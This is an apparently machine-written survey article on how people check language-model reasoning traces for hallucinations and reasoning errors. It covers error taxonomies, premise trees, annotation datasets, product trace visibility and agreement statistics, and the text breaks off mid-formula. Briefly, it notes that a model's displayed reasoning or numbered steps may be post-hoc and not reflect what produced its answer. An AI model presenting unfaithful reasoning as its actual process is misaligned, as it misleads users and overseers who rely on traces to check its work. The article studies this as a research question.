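# Human checking of reasoning steps to find hallucinations and reasoning errors in language model answers

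## Hallucinations, reasoning errors and the steps a model shows

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often write out reasoning along with an answer. This reasoning may be a long text before the answer or a set of numbered steps within it. Human checking of reasoning steps means reading the reasoning to check whether its facts are true and relevant to the question, and whether each conclusion follows. The checker may be a reader, who judges the text as an ordinary user would, or an annotator, who labels each step under a fixed protocol.

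*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its tool for finding errors in model reasoning with a question about how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The model puts the launch in 1992 and subtracts 1992 from 2025 to get 33. The subtraction is correct, but the space shuttle Discovery carried Hubble into orbit in April 1990, so the answer should be 35.

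A reasoning trace is the visible text that a model produces before its final answer. A step is the smallest unit of a trace that a checker judges on its own, usually a sentence or a numbered line. A premise is a fact or earlier step that a later step depends on, as the subtraction here depends on the launch date.

### Hallucination is relative to a reference

In everyday use, "hallucination" means that a model has made something up, but it can be hard to decide what to check the output against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is then asked where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarization might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works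 on general question answering might not, because it is true.

Liu and colleagues trace the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarization then applied it to anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. They came to use "intrinsic hallucination" for a statement that contradicts the document and "extrinsic hallucination" for one that the document neither confirms nor refutes. As models began to answer questions without a document, the word increasingly came to mean factual error.

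The definition that Liu and colleagues propose makes the reference explicit. An evaluator first specifies a reference world model *W*, which is whatever fixes the truth for the task: a document, a database, the historical record. The evaluator also chooses a conflict policy *P*, which settles which source wins when two disagree. The output *y* that a model gives to an input *x* then breaks down into a set *C*(*y*) of single claims, and a truth function assigns each claim *c* one of three values:

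$$T_{W,P}(x,c) \in \{\text{true}, \text{false}, \text{unknown}\}$$

The output contains a hallucination if and only if at least one claim in *C*(*y*) is false. With the historical record as *W*, the Hubble trace contains a false claim (Hubble launched in 1992), a true one (2025 minus 1992 is 33) and a false conclusion (33 years passed). The result would be different if the user had supplied a museum leaflet that misprinted the launch year as 1992 instead of 1990, and had asked for an answer from the leaflet alone. Under that policy, 33 would be correct, and a model that answered 35 from memory would contradict its source.

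*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, distinguishes factuality, which is whether a claim is correct, from source faithfulness, which is whether the supplied evidence supports it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between factuality hallucinations and faithfulness hallucinations, but the vocabulary is not settled. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claims that the regulator rejected it. The summary is factually wrong, and it is classed as unfaithful in one scheme and as an intrinsic hallucination in another.

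Definitions of hallucination also differ on claims that nobody can confirm. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a model invents a capital for Freedonia, a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, and adds that two million people live there. They count the capital as false but the population only as unknown, and their definition does not treat unknown claims as hallucinations. Yu and colleagues define hallucination more broadly, as generated content that the task's reference does not support. They add that missing support means different things in different tasks. If an answer must come from a supplied document, a claim absent from that document is a hallucination, but in an open search, failure to find a source does not show that a claim is false.

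The wider definition suits people who check steps, because they often can't show that a claim is false, only that they found no support for it. That is reason enough to withhold belief, even if the claim later turns out to be true.

### Fabricated knowledge, misapplied knowledge and reasoning errors

The launch date of 1992 is an example of fabricated knowledge, meaning a fact, source or rule that is false or does not exist. "Fabricated" does not imply intent here. Yu and colleagues point out that hallucination and deception can produce the same false statement, and that calling it deception requires evidence of deliberate concealment or strategic misrepresentation. A reader finds fabricated knowledge by looking up the stated fact, source or rule.

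Suppose the trace had instead read "Astronauts repaired Hubble in 1993; 2025 minus 1993 is 32." Both statements are true, but 32 is the wrong answer because the question was about the launch. This error is called misapplied knowledge, which means using a real fact, source or rule where it does not apply or does not support the claim. Looking up the date will not expose the mistake, because a search will confirm that there was a repair mission in 1993. The reader has to compare the fact with the question to see that it is the wrong fact.

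A different trace might read, "Hubble launched in 1990; 2025 minus 1990 is 33." The premise is true and relevant, but the subtraction is wrong. A step that does not follow from its premises is a reasoning error, and the term covers missing steps as well as wrong calculations. The reader can find this error by redoing the subtraction, without an outside source.

Chen and colleagues build their tool around two checks, one comparing claims about the world with evidence from the web and the other testing whether a step follows from its stated premises. Yu and colleagues similarly record whether an error starts with an unsupported premise or an invalid inference. Misapplied knowledge is hard to place in either scheme. The 1993 date passes a fact check, and whether a logic check catches the error depends on the wording. "Repaired in 1993, so 32 years since launch" is plainly an invalid inference.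 A trace that contains only the date, the subtraction and the answer "32" is much harder to fault, because every line in it is correct. That seems a good reason to keep misapplied knowledge as a separate category.

Checkers can also easily misjudge where an error began. Yu and colleagues cite work on graph colouring, a puzzle in which no two connected points may share a colour, showing that a model's mistakes may start with invented connections, followed by coherent deductions from the wrong graph. The bad colouring then looks like a failure of logic, even though the model reasoned correctly from a fabricated premise.

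### Why the answer alone is not enough

Two of the Hubble traces above end in 33, one because of a false date and the other because of a bad subtraction. Someone who sees only the number and knows it should be 35 can tell that something went wrong, but not whether the trace needs a better source for the date or correct arithmetic.

Yu and colleagues work through two longer cases of this sort. In one, a model gives the remainder of 1024 divided by 33 as 29 instead of 1. It makes three more remainder errors and reuses the wrong values in later products, so the final answer agrees with the working but both are wrong. In the other, the model must decide which sets of clues are enough to determine a number. It correctly finds that two pairs of clues each give 43, wrongly accepts another pair, and then picks a multiple-choice option that contradicts its own valid results. Grading by final answer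 marks both cases wrong but doesn't show that they need different corrections. The remainder problem needs a correction at the earliest bad step and in everything that depends on it, while the clue problem needs someone to recheck how the results match the options.

A model can also reach a correct answer through faulty steps. Suppose a model is asked how old Hubble was in 2025, and it says that the telescope launched in 1992 and that 2025 minus 1992 is 35. The launch was in 1990 and the subtraction should give 33, but the two errors cancel, so anyone who grades only the answer will pass it. A reader who trusts the trace will believe the false launch date and get the next question about Hubble's age wrong. Yu and colleagues give a similar warning based on audits in medicine and chemistry, where a correct answer did not make the accompanying rationale valid evidence.

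Not every trace is worth checking. Most people could look up Hubble's launch date and do the subtraction faster than they could inspect a model's reasoning, and some answers, such as code, can be tested directly. Traces are also long. The 13 that Chen and colleagues used to evaluate their tool ran from 28 to 154 statements. Some errors in traces are harmless, such as a first guess of 1992 that the model corrects to 1990 two lines later.

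Reading the steps is most worthwhile when nobody can independently confirm the answer, or when someone will rely on the reasoning as well as the result. Eight of the nine users Chen and colleagues surveyed reported reviewing reasoning traces sometimes or often, although the team had deliberately recruited people with long experience of such models.

### What products show in 2026

How much a reader can check depends on which text the product displays. A full trace is the model's unedited working. A reasoning summary is a shortened version shown in place of the trace. A post-hoc explanation is a justification the model writes after its answer is fixed, for instance when a user asks why the answer is 33.

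For the Hubble question, a full trace would contain the wrong launch date, 1992, and a reader could look it up. A summary might read only "recalled the launch date and subtracted it from 2025", which describes the trace accurately but omits the wrong date. Yu and colleagues argue that a summary lets readers check what it discloses but cannot establish what happened in the steps it omits. A checker should mark those steps "unknown" rather than "no error found".

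The best-known commercial products show either a summary of the model's reasoning or nothing. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, and the newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, omit it unless the developer asks for it. In the Claude app, users can open a "Thinking" section above the response. Anthropic's help page *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* describes this section as a summary and recommends reading it to verify how Claude arrived at its conclusion. This overstates how much users can verify from a shortened account. The page also warns that the text sometimes breaks off when safety systems detect a risk of misuse.

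OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, through its developer interface, and it provides a summary only to developers who opt in. Its documentation gives a sample summary for a question about the capital of France. Most of the sample is about keeping the reply brief and perhaps adding some charm, so there is little to check except that the capital is Paris. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, developers there also receive only the final output by default, and the optional summaries can be empty for simple requests. xAI offers summaries for Grok 4.7, according to its *Model Capabilities*.

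Some models provide full reasoning traces. The Chinese company DeepSeek returns the chain of thought alongside the answer, according to its *Thinking Mode* documentation. Chen and colleagues compared seven providers in March 2026 and found raw reasoning in the user interfaces of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral, and summaries in those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. They also listed Anthropic's developer interface as returning raw reasoning, which no longer matches Anthropic's documentation. OpenAI also publishes the gpt-oss models, which people can run on their own machines, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can pass along the raw text.

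Numbered steps inside the answer are separate from the model's thinking and can be written after it has found the result. In a sample exchange from Anthropic, a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary of Claude's thinking goes through three divisions and reaches 21. Claude then begins its visible response by saying it will use the Euclidean algorithm, and sets out the method as though for the first time. These steps match the earlier working, but they are a post-hoc explanation because Claude already had the answer. A user who doesn't open the summary sees only this explanation.

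Process faithfulness means that a trace reflects what determined the answer. Even a full trace may lack it, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it does not know for certain whether Claude's displayed thinking has it. A reader can still check the statements in the trace, and can find that Hubble did not launch in 1992 without knowing whether the model used that date to reach its answer.

### Four measures of checking

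To find out how well people or programs check reasoning, experimenters give them a mix of flawed and sound traces and count what they flag. Suppose that a reader goes through 100 traces, 40 of which contain an error, with these hypothetical results:

| | Reader flags it | Reader passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed traces | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Sound traces | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

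The detection rate is the share of flawed traces that the reader flags, 30 of 40, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound traces that the reader flags, 12 of 60, or 20%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 30 of 42, or about 71%.

Suppose that the reader flags 30 of the 40 flawed traces and, in 20 of those, also names the step that contains the error. Localization accuracy is then 20 out of 40, or 50%. Dividing by only the 30 flagged traces would give 67%. A reader who rejects the original Hubble trace but blames the subtraction has detected the flaw without locating it.

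A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, since a reader who flags everything detects every error. Precision depends on how common errors are. If the same reader checked 400 traces, again with 40 flawed ones, and both rates stayed the same, the reader would still catch 30 flawed traces but would now also flag 72 sound ones. Precision would fall from 71% to 29%. If errors are rarer in everyday use, an experiment with a large share of flawed traces will therefore overstate how trustworthy a checker's flags would be there.

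All of these measures except localization accuracy can also apply to single steps. Chen and colleagues calculate precision and recall (another name for the detection rate) over the statements within each trace. On their longest trace, which has 154 statements, the tool had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.05. It flagged every flawed statement, but about 19 in 20 of the statements it flagged were sound. Their overall scores are plain averages across the 13 traces, so a trace of 28 statements counts as much as the one with 154.

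## How an answer is divided into steps that can be checked

Counting the flawed steps in a trace requires first deciding where each step begins and ends. Chen and colleagues split a trace into sentences, classify each sentence by its role, set aside those that make no checkable claim, and link the rest to their premises. The checker then asks whether each remaining step is true and whether it follows from its premises, and marks everything that depends on a failed step.

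Suppose that the Hubble trace runs to six sentences:

1. The question asks for the years between Hubble's launch and 2025. (setup)
2. First I need the launch year. (plan)
3. Hubble launched in 1992. (fact retrieval)
4. The gap is 2025 minus 1992, which is 33. (computation)
5. That looks right. (self-check)
6. The answer is 33 years. (final answer)

### Splitting, sorting and filtering

The sentence is a convenient unit, but it can be too large. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a method for mapping long traces, divides a sentence when its clauses do different jobs. "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" becomes two steps, one that states a result and one that starts a check. Yu and colleagues point out that a single sentence may also contain several calculations that need separate checks, and that merging a correct operation with a faulty one makes the first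 error harder to locate. If the step "Hubble launched in 1990, and 2025 minus 1990 is 33" is flagged, the reader can't tell from the flag whether to distrust the date or the subtraction.

Chen and colleagues use eight roles: the six in the Hubble example, one for expressing uncertainty, and one for combining results. A step's role suggests how to check it. The checker can look for a source for a retrieved fact, redo a computation, or compare a setup sentence with the question. Roles also help people find the parts of an answer they want to see. Some of the users Chen and colleagues surveyed looked first at the model's plan, while others went straight to key assumptions or results.

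The next stage removes sentences 2 and 5 because they make no claim that can be verified. In the 13 traces that Chen and colleagues annotated, this filter removed about 42% of the sentences, leaving 1,171 checkable sentences out of 2,030.

Some of the discarded remarks are informative, however. Lee and colleagues examined three reasoning models' comments on their own earlier steps in mathematics and science problems. Another language model judged 78.1% of the steps with favourable comments to be correct, against 66.2% of those with uncertain comments and 45.6% of those with negative ones. A reader short of time could reasonably start with the steps that drew negative or uncertain comments. A favourable comment is weak reassurance, since more than a fifth of the steps with favourable comments were judged wrong.

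### Premise trees

Four sentences of the Hubble trace remain. With each step placed above its premises, they form a tree:

```
6. The answer is 33 years.                        inherits the error
└── 4. The gap is 2025 minus 1992, which is 33.   follows, but inherits the error
    ├── 1. The question asks for the years
    │      between Hubble's launch and 2025.      true
    └── 3. Hubble launched in 1992.               false
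```

Steps 1 and 3 are leaves, meaning they don't depend on any earlier step. The checker compares step 1 with the question and step 3 with a source, and finds that step 3 is wrong. Step 4 follows from its premises, since 33 would be correct if Hubble had launched in 1992, but its conclusion is false, and so is the final answer. To repair the trace, someone has to correct the date and redo steps 4 and 6, but can leave step 1 unchanged.

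Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, call a trace with such links a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC. They define the premises $P_i$ of a step $s_i$ as a set of earlier steps with two properties. Write $F(s \mid P) = 1$ if a checker can verify step $s$ from the set $P$ alone, and 0 otherwise. Then

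$$F(s_i \mid P_i) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad F(s_i \mid P_i \setminus \{s_j\}) = 0 \ \text{ for every } s_j \in P_i.$$

The first condition requires the premises to be sufficient, and the second requires each one to be necessary. For step 4 of the Hubble trace, the premises are steps 1 and 3. Without step 3 there is no reason to subtract 1992, and step 2 would add nothing.

Mukherjee and colleagues distinguish native errors, which are mistakes in a step itself, from accumulation errors, which are valid steps that rely on a wrong premise. To find native errors, a language model first checks each step on its own for mathematical mistakes, then checks it against its premises for logical ones. A program then follows the links between steps and their premises, and marks any otherwise correct step with a wrong premise as an accumulation error.

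The links help most with inherited (accumulation) errors. On flawed solutions to grade-school word problems, GPT-4o correctly labelled only 13.2% of these errors when it had the whole preceding text, but 44.9% when it worked from premises it had picked out itself. For native errors, the share rose less, from 48.2% to 55.1%. According to the paper's abstract, overall accuracy rose by 6 to 16 percentage points, but the full results range from a gain of about 17 points to a loss of about 5. The loss came from the smallest Llama model on competition mathematics.

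The abstract reports that even open-source models find 90% of the correct premise links, a measure called recall. This holds for the larger models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, which found about 97% on all four problem sets, but the small Qwen 2.5 7B found between 60% and 73%. Precision was lower, and on competition mathematics about 30% of the links that Llama 70B proposed were wrong. The reference links also came from a language model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Two of the researchers checked 71 of its annotations and disagreed with four, so the reference links seem decent, but the 90% still measures agreement with another model more than with people.

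Mukherjee and colleagues argue that recall matters most, because a missing premise can make a step impossible to verify while an extra one does no harm. The second claim seems too strong, because their method will mark a sound step as an accumulation error if the extra premise is wrong.

They also tried asking about each pair of steps separately instead of asking for all of a step's premises at once. On correct solutions to the grade-school problems, this raised GPT-4o's recall from 93.7% to 99.0% but cut its precision from 89.4% to 75.3%. The models tended to link steps that were only indirectly related, as if step 6 of the Hubble trace depended directly on step 3. Pairwise questions also take a lot of computation for long traces, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of steps.

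### Judging facts and inferences separately

PARC is designed for mathematics, where the problem usually supplies the facts. None of its error types covers a false launch date. If nothing marks step 3 as wrong, steps 4 and 6 will pass too. Chen and colleagues use PARC's method for finding premises but also check facts against the web.

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, deal with general-knowledge questions. Their dataset, REVEAL, has a main part with 1,002 answers from three language models, divided into 3,360 steps. Human annotators label each step in this order:

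- **Relevance:** whether the step helps to answer the question.
- **Type:** whether it introduces an outside fact, draws an inference from earlier steps, or does both.
- **Attribution:** for an outside fact, whether a Wikipedia paragraph fully supports it, partly supports it, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators see up to three paragraphs.
- **Logic:** for an inference, whether it follows from the earlier steps, on the assumption that all the stated facts are true.

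Attribution is a separate task from the rest, and different people can do it. Jacovi and colleagues found that reading a source closely and testing an argument can interfere with each other. In their example, a model says that Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The Texas figure is wrong, but the conclusion counts as logically correct because it follows from the stated figures. Under the same rule, the Hubble subtraction passes the logic check and the date fails attribution. The whole answer then fails, because every step has to pass.

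In the main part of REVEAL, 77.3% of answers had at least one step without full support, while only 18.5% had a logically incorrect step. The first figure overstates how often the models got facts wrong. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps and found that 21 were true. In 13 of those, the retrieved paragraph was relevant, but the annotator would have needed further knowledge, such as what the abbreviation ACM stands for. Another true step lacked support because, once split from the rest of the answer, it mentioned only "Brown", and the search found no evidence about the basketball player Jaylen Brown.

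In REVEAL, labeling a step irrelevant does not invalidate the answer. If an answer about Hubble's launch date brings in the date of the 1993 repair mission, the annotator has to catch the mistake at the later inference that treats the repair date as the launch date. REVEAL also has no label for an error inherited from an earlier step. If a logical step is wrong, the correctness of the logical steps after it is undefined.

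### Mapping traces that double back

REVEAL's answers average 3.4 steps. Traces from reasoning models can be more than a hundred times as long. Lee and colleagues found that the model QwQ-32B averaged about 456 steps on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Such traces contain reconsidered steps and abandoned attempts as well as premises and conclusions, so ReasoningFlow represents them as a graph with several kinds of link.

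Each node in the graph is a step, and there are eight types. The three main ones are Reasoning (an inference or calculation), Planning (what to do next) and Reflection (a comment on earlier steps). The others are Fact, Restatement, Assumption, Example and Conclusion. Another label, Context, covers text the user supplied.

There are 14 types of edge, or link, and they always run from an earlier step to a later one:

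| What the link shows | Edge types |
|---|---|
| How a step derives from earlier ones | infer, execute (carry out a plan), restate, elaborate-fact, exemplify |
| How a plan arises or changes | proceed, verify, decompose (split into smaller plans), backtrack |
| What a comment conveys about an earlier step | positive, negative, uncertain |
| Whether a later statement agrees with an earlier one | support, attack |

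In the Hubble trace, an "execute" edge would run from the plan for finding the launch year to the line that gives the year, and an "infer" edge would run from that line to the subtraction. A "positive" edge would run from the subtraction to "That looks right". If the model then wrote "No, Hubble launched in 1990", an "attack" edge would connect the old date to the new one. A plain premise tree cannot show this last relation.

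Lee and colleagues had people annotate 31 traces, then used Google's Gemini models to annotate 1,260 more. Measured against the human annotations, the models' labels scored 0.865 for node types and 0.646 for edges, where 1 is perfect. Working out what a step does (its node type) is evidently easier than working out what it depends on (its edges). The graph doesn't show whether a step is correct, which requires a separate judgement.

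### Naming the errors

Once a checker finds a bad step, a taxonomy gives it a name. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, use nine categories for school mathematics:

| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Calculation error | A calculation gives the wrong result |
| Counting error | The model miscounts |
| Context value error | A value does not match the one in the problem |
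| Hallucination | The model adds fictitious, unrelated statements that contradict the question |
| Unit conversion error | A conversion between units is wrong |
| Operator error | One operator is wrong, such as plus for minus |
| Formula confusion error | A formula appears where it does not apply |
| Missing step | The reasoning lacks a necessary step |
| Contradictory step | A later step is inconsistent with an earlier one |

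Formula confusion is a form of misapplied knowledge. Hallucination has a much narrower meaning here than in the rest of the field. A false launch date has no obvious place in the table, because the question never gave the correct date. The categories also don't cover inherited errors. To build their 1,800 test cases, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 insert one error of one type into one step of a correct solution, so the cases don't test combinations of different error types. Inserted errors may also be unrealistically easy to spot. Mukherjee and colleagues found that models were consistently better at spotting them than errors that had arisen naturally.

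Fine distinctions between error types are hard to apply. Li and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 on the grade-school problems, and it found the first wrong step in 84% of cases but identified the error type in only 52%. Models often mistook other errors for calculation errors and had the most trouble recognising missing steps. Mukherjee and colleagues merged their mathematical and logical error categories when scoring because models often confused the two.

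Later lists of error types fill some of the gaps. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) groups together errors that come from misunderstanding the problem. These include 53 errors in which the model ignored a stated condition and 31 in which it introduced a new one, compared with a total of 32 errors in knowledge of mathematical concepts. The list also has a class for a wrong final value after a correct derivation. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes FG-PRM, a model trained to detect six types of error in individual steps, with fabrication and factual inconsistency as separate types.

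Another approach classifies an error by the part of the argument it affects. *Mirages of Logic*, a 2026 survey described by Yu and colleagues, distinguishes premise, operation, logic and conclusion hallucinations. The Hubble date is a premise error in this scheme. Yu and colleagues note that the survey's labels do not record whether later steps reuse an error, what the interface hides, or whether the system should have released the answer.

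Their own record, UIPCA, is meant to add this information. It has five fields:

- **U:** an unsupported premise.
- **I:** an invalid inference.
- **P:** propagation, meaning that later steps reuse a confirmed error.
- **C:** a contradiction between the answer and the visible trace.
- **A:** an action, such as releasing an answer, that breaks a policy fixed in advance.

The checker sets each field to 1 if they confirm the failure, 0 if they rule it out, and ⊥ if the evidence is insufficient. The Hubble trace gets U = 1, I = 0, P = 1 and C = 0, since the final answer matches the faulty working. A is ⊥ because nobody has set a policy. I and P are 1 in the remainder problem from the previous section, and I and C are 1 in the puzzle about clues.

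UIPCA does not show the type or severity of a mistake. A wrong sum and a bad deduction both appear as I = 1 unless the checker adds a separate label. Yu and colleagues observe that an unsupported premise can be serious even if no later step uses it, and that a long failed branch can be harmless if the model discards it.

### Where division breaks down

**Self-corrections.** Suppose a trace reads: "Hubble launched in 1992. No, it was 1990. 2025 minus 1990 is 35." The first sentence is false, but nothing depends on it. A checker who assumes that each step depends on all the steps around it will wrongly report that a later step inherited the error. Such mistakes could easily add up. Lee and colleagues found that models went back to check a step an average of 19.1 times per trace while still working towards an answer. A correction also doesn't prove that the earlier step was wrong. Where models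 explicitly corrected themselves, an automatic judge rated 64% of the original steps as correct, compared with 84% of the replacements. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, four of the nine users said they couldn't follow the reasoning from premises to conclusions when a trace contained corrections or branches.

**Deliberate assumptions.** A model may write "Suppose Hubble launched in 1992" only to reject the idea because the telescope sent back its first image in 1990. A fact check of the supposition alone would flag it as an error, even though the reasoning is sound. ReasoningFlow labels the supposition as an Assumption, and the validity of any steps that rely on it then also depends on that assumption.

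Lee and colleagues found that 79.6% of the erroneous steps in reasoning models' traces had no connection to the final answer. Another 6.0% contributed to a correct answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one. These figures rely on automatic labels, but they suggest that a reader checking an answer should work backwards from it and skip steps that don't contribute to it.

This shortcut can miss an important omission. Chen and colleagues describe a trace about which New York Yankees player drew the most walks in 1977. The model collected facts about one candidate, Roy White, then dropped that line of reasoning without comparing him with other players. A reader who follows only the links behind the final answer would never reach the place where that comparison should have been.

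**Unstated assumptions.** Even the corrected Hubble calculation relies on an unstated assumption. Subtracting 1990 from 2025 gives 35, but Hubble launched in April, so in January 2025 only 34 full years had passed. The answer of 35 assumes that the question asks for the difference between calendar years. Since the trace never states this, no set of earlier steps fully justifies the conclusion, and so no set meets PARC's definition of premises. The logic check that Chen and colleagues use flags any such gap, even a trivial one. Yu and colleagues recommend marking a dependency as unknown when a trace leaves out something it needs.

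Dividing an answer into smaller steps makes an error easier to locate only if the error lies within a single step. Suppose a model adds three quantities of 2.4 by rounding each to 2 and reporting a total of 6. Each rounding is correct, and so is the addition, but the true total is 7.2. The mistake was to round before adding, which is an error in the order of the steps rather than in any one of them.

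Stated confidence can rise gradually in the same way. In the Yankees trace, the model first gave some statistics and said it was not sure of them. Later steps repeated the statistics as established facts, although the model had found no new evidence. Each repetition matches the one before it, so someone who compares only neighbouring steps will find nothing wrong. If the model stated its doubt in a separate sentence, the filter for checkable claims may remove that sentence.

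The repair-mission trace from the previous section also passes a line-by-line check. Its error becomes obvious when the reader combines the lines into one claim, that Hubble launched 32 years before 2025 because astronauts repaired it in 1993, and compares that claim with the question.

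## How annotators label steps and how far they agree

Once a trace is divided into steps, annotators still need a rule for what to mark. In the six-sentence Hubble trace, step 3 gives a false launch date, which makes the subtraction and the final answer wrong too. Annotators might mark only step 3, rate each step on a scale, or mark every step that the false date affects. Their labels would differ even if they all understood the trace in the same way.

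### Marking only the first error

The quickest approach is to read to the first wrong step, mark it and stop. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues built the BIG-Bench Mistake dataset this way in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). It has 2,186 traces in which Google's PaLM 2 model works through puzzles such as sorting words or tracking shuffled objects. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues applied the same rule in *ProcessBench* (2024) to 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade school to olympiad level. Researchers still test error-finding models on ProcessBench, as in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

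Annotators stop at the first error because later steps become hard to judge. If a solution gets x = 2 where it should have x = 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still not lead to the correct answer. Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of such steps debatable.

The drawback is that annotators don't record what happens after the first error. In an example from Tyen and colleagues, the model has to put four words in alphabetical order. It leaves out "hypochlorite" in its fourth step but puts it back in the right place in its answer. The annotation is "step 4", the same as if the word had stayed missing. Annotators would not record a second, unrelated mistake either.

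A "correct" label on an earlier step may also mean only that the annotator did not mark that step as the first error. Potato's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)* describes an annotation tool that uses first-error mode by default. When the annotator clicks the first wrong step, the tool automatically marks every step before it as correct.

### Rating each step

For PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 step labels released in 2023, labellers rated each step of a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems +1, 0 or −1. A rating of 0 meant that the step was not wrong but made no progress. In one example, the model had to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The labeller gave 0 to the first two steps, which state the goal and the method, and −1 to the third, which wrongly equates 200,000 with 2⁵ × 10⁴ (320,000). The labeller also rated four alternative versions of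 the third step, and spent about four and a half minutes on the whole record.

The middle rating, 0, separates filler from steps that make progress, but the scale combines correctness and usefulness. An annotator could reasonably give 0 to the line "Astronauts repaired Hubble in 1993", which is true but doesn't help. That rating would not show that the model was about to treat 1993 as the launch date.

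In the project's second phase, labelling stopped at the first error, so much of PRM800K lacks labels for later steps, as the first-error sets do. Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 complete solutions in its test data that were suitable for testing whether a model can find errors. The project screened labellers on 30 common questions and later mixed in solutions with known labels. These checks catch careless labellers, but they don't measure how often two careful labellers would disagree.

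### Marking every error

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had annotators judge all 1,860 steps of 200 olympiad-level solutions. The annotators marked a step wrong if it rested on a mistake, even if its own logic was valid. Under this rule, an annotator would mark the date, the subtraction and the answer in the Hubble trace as wrong. This strict rule suits proofs, which earn full marks only if every step holds, but it does not separate native errors from inherited ones. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of familiar puzzles with altered details, labels inherited errors separately, as "cascading error". Its annotators could record several errors in one step and were told to mark an error when in doubt. That instruction should raise both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

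Annotators need a rule for labeling omissions, because an omission isn't in any one step. If a proof never considers one of the possible cases, Hard2Verify's annotators mark its last step as incorrect. The label shows that the proof fails, but a reader who checks that step may find nothing wrong with what it says.

Labelling every step becomes impractical in the long traces of reasoning models. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, therefore had GPT-4 group the steps into sections, each covering one subtask. Their dataset, DeltaBench, has 1,236 traces with an average of 16 sections. Annotators judge whether each section is correct and whether it helps to reach the right answer. If a section is flawed, they identify the first wrong step, explain the error and correct it. They also note where the model reconsiders its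 work and whether it does so correctly. The annotations therefore include mistakes that the model later repairs, but may miss a second mistake in the same section.

Other studies deliberately leave out mistakes that the model later corrects. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) deals with AI agents, which carry out tasks through long series of actions, and its annotators choose only an error that is responsible for the final failure. If a trace reads "Hubble launched in 1992. No, it was 1990", they would ignore the first sentence. This rule is sensible for explaining why an agent failed, but less useful for measuring how often a model states falsehoods.

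Whether a model has corrected a mistake can depend on how correction is defined. For *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers inserted errors into reasoning traces and let models continue. Two annotators reviewed 500 of the results. In some, the model reached the right answer without mentioning the inserted error. The study's automatic judge counted these as self-corrections, but both annotators said the model had bypassed the error. The annotators followed the study's written definition, while the judge's instructions differed from it.

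The main sets differ in who did the labelling as well as in what they marked:

| Set | Size | Annotators | What they mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Mistake (2023) | 2,186 traces | At least three non-experts per trace; mostly a program for one of the five tasks | First error |
| PRM800K (2023) | About 800,000 step labels | Labellers screened on 30 questions | Each step, on a three-point scale |
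| ProcessBench (2024) | 3,400 solutions | Three to five people per solution, with doctoral-level mathematics | First error |
| DeltaBench (2025) | 1,236 long traces | Graduates with master's degrees or doctorates | Each section |
| Hard2Verify (2025) | 200 solutions, 1,860 steps | 52 people, 35 with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field | Each step |

### Measuring agreement

If two people label the same steps independently, the obvious measure is the share on which they agree. Most steps are sound in many traces, however, and then two annotators will agree often even if they never find the same error. Suppose that A and B each label 100 steps:

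| | B: sound | B: flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| A: flawed | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

A and B agree on 90 steps, but both flagged only two of the 12 steps that at least one of them flagged. Someone who labelled all the steps sound without reading them would agree with A on 93 steps, three more than B does.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would arise if each annotator kept the same overall proportions but assigned the labels at random:

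$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here both would say "sound" by chance on 0.93 × 0.93 of the steps and "flawed" on 0.07 × 0.07, so $p_e$ is about 0.87. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.87}{1 - 0.87} \approx 0.23.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotator who doesn't read gets exactly 0. If half the steps had been flawed and A and B had still agreed on 90, with five disagreements in each direction, $p_e$ would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

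Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

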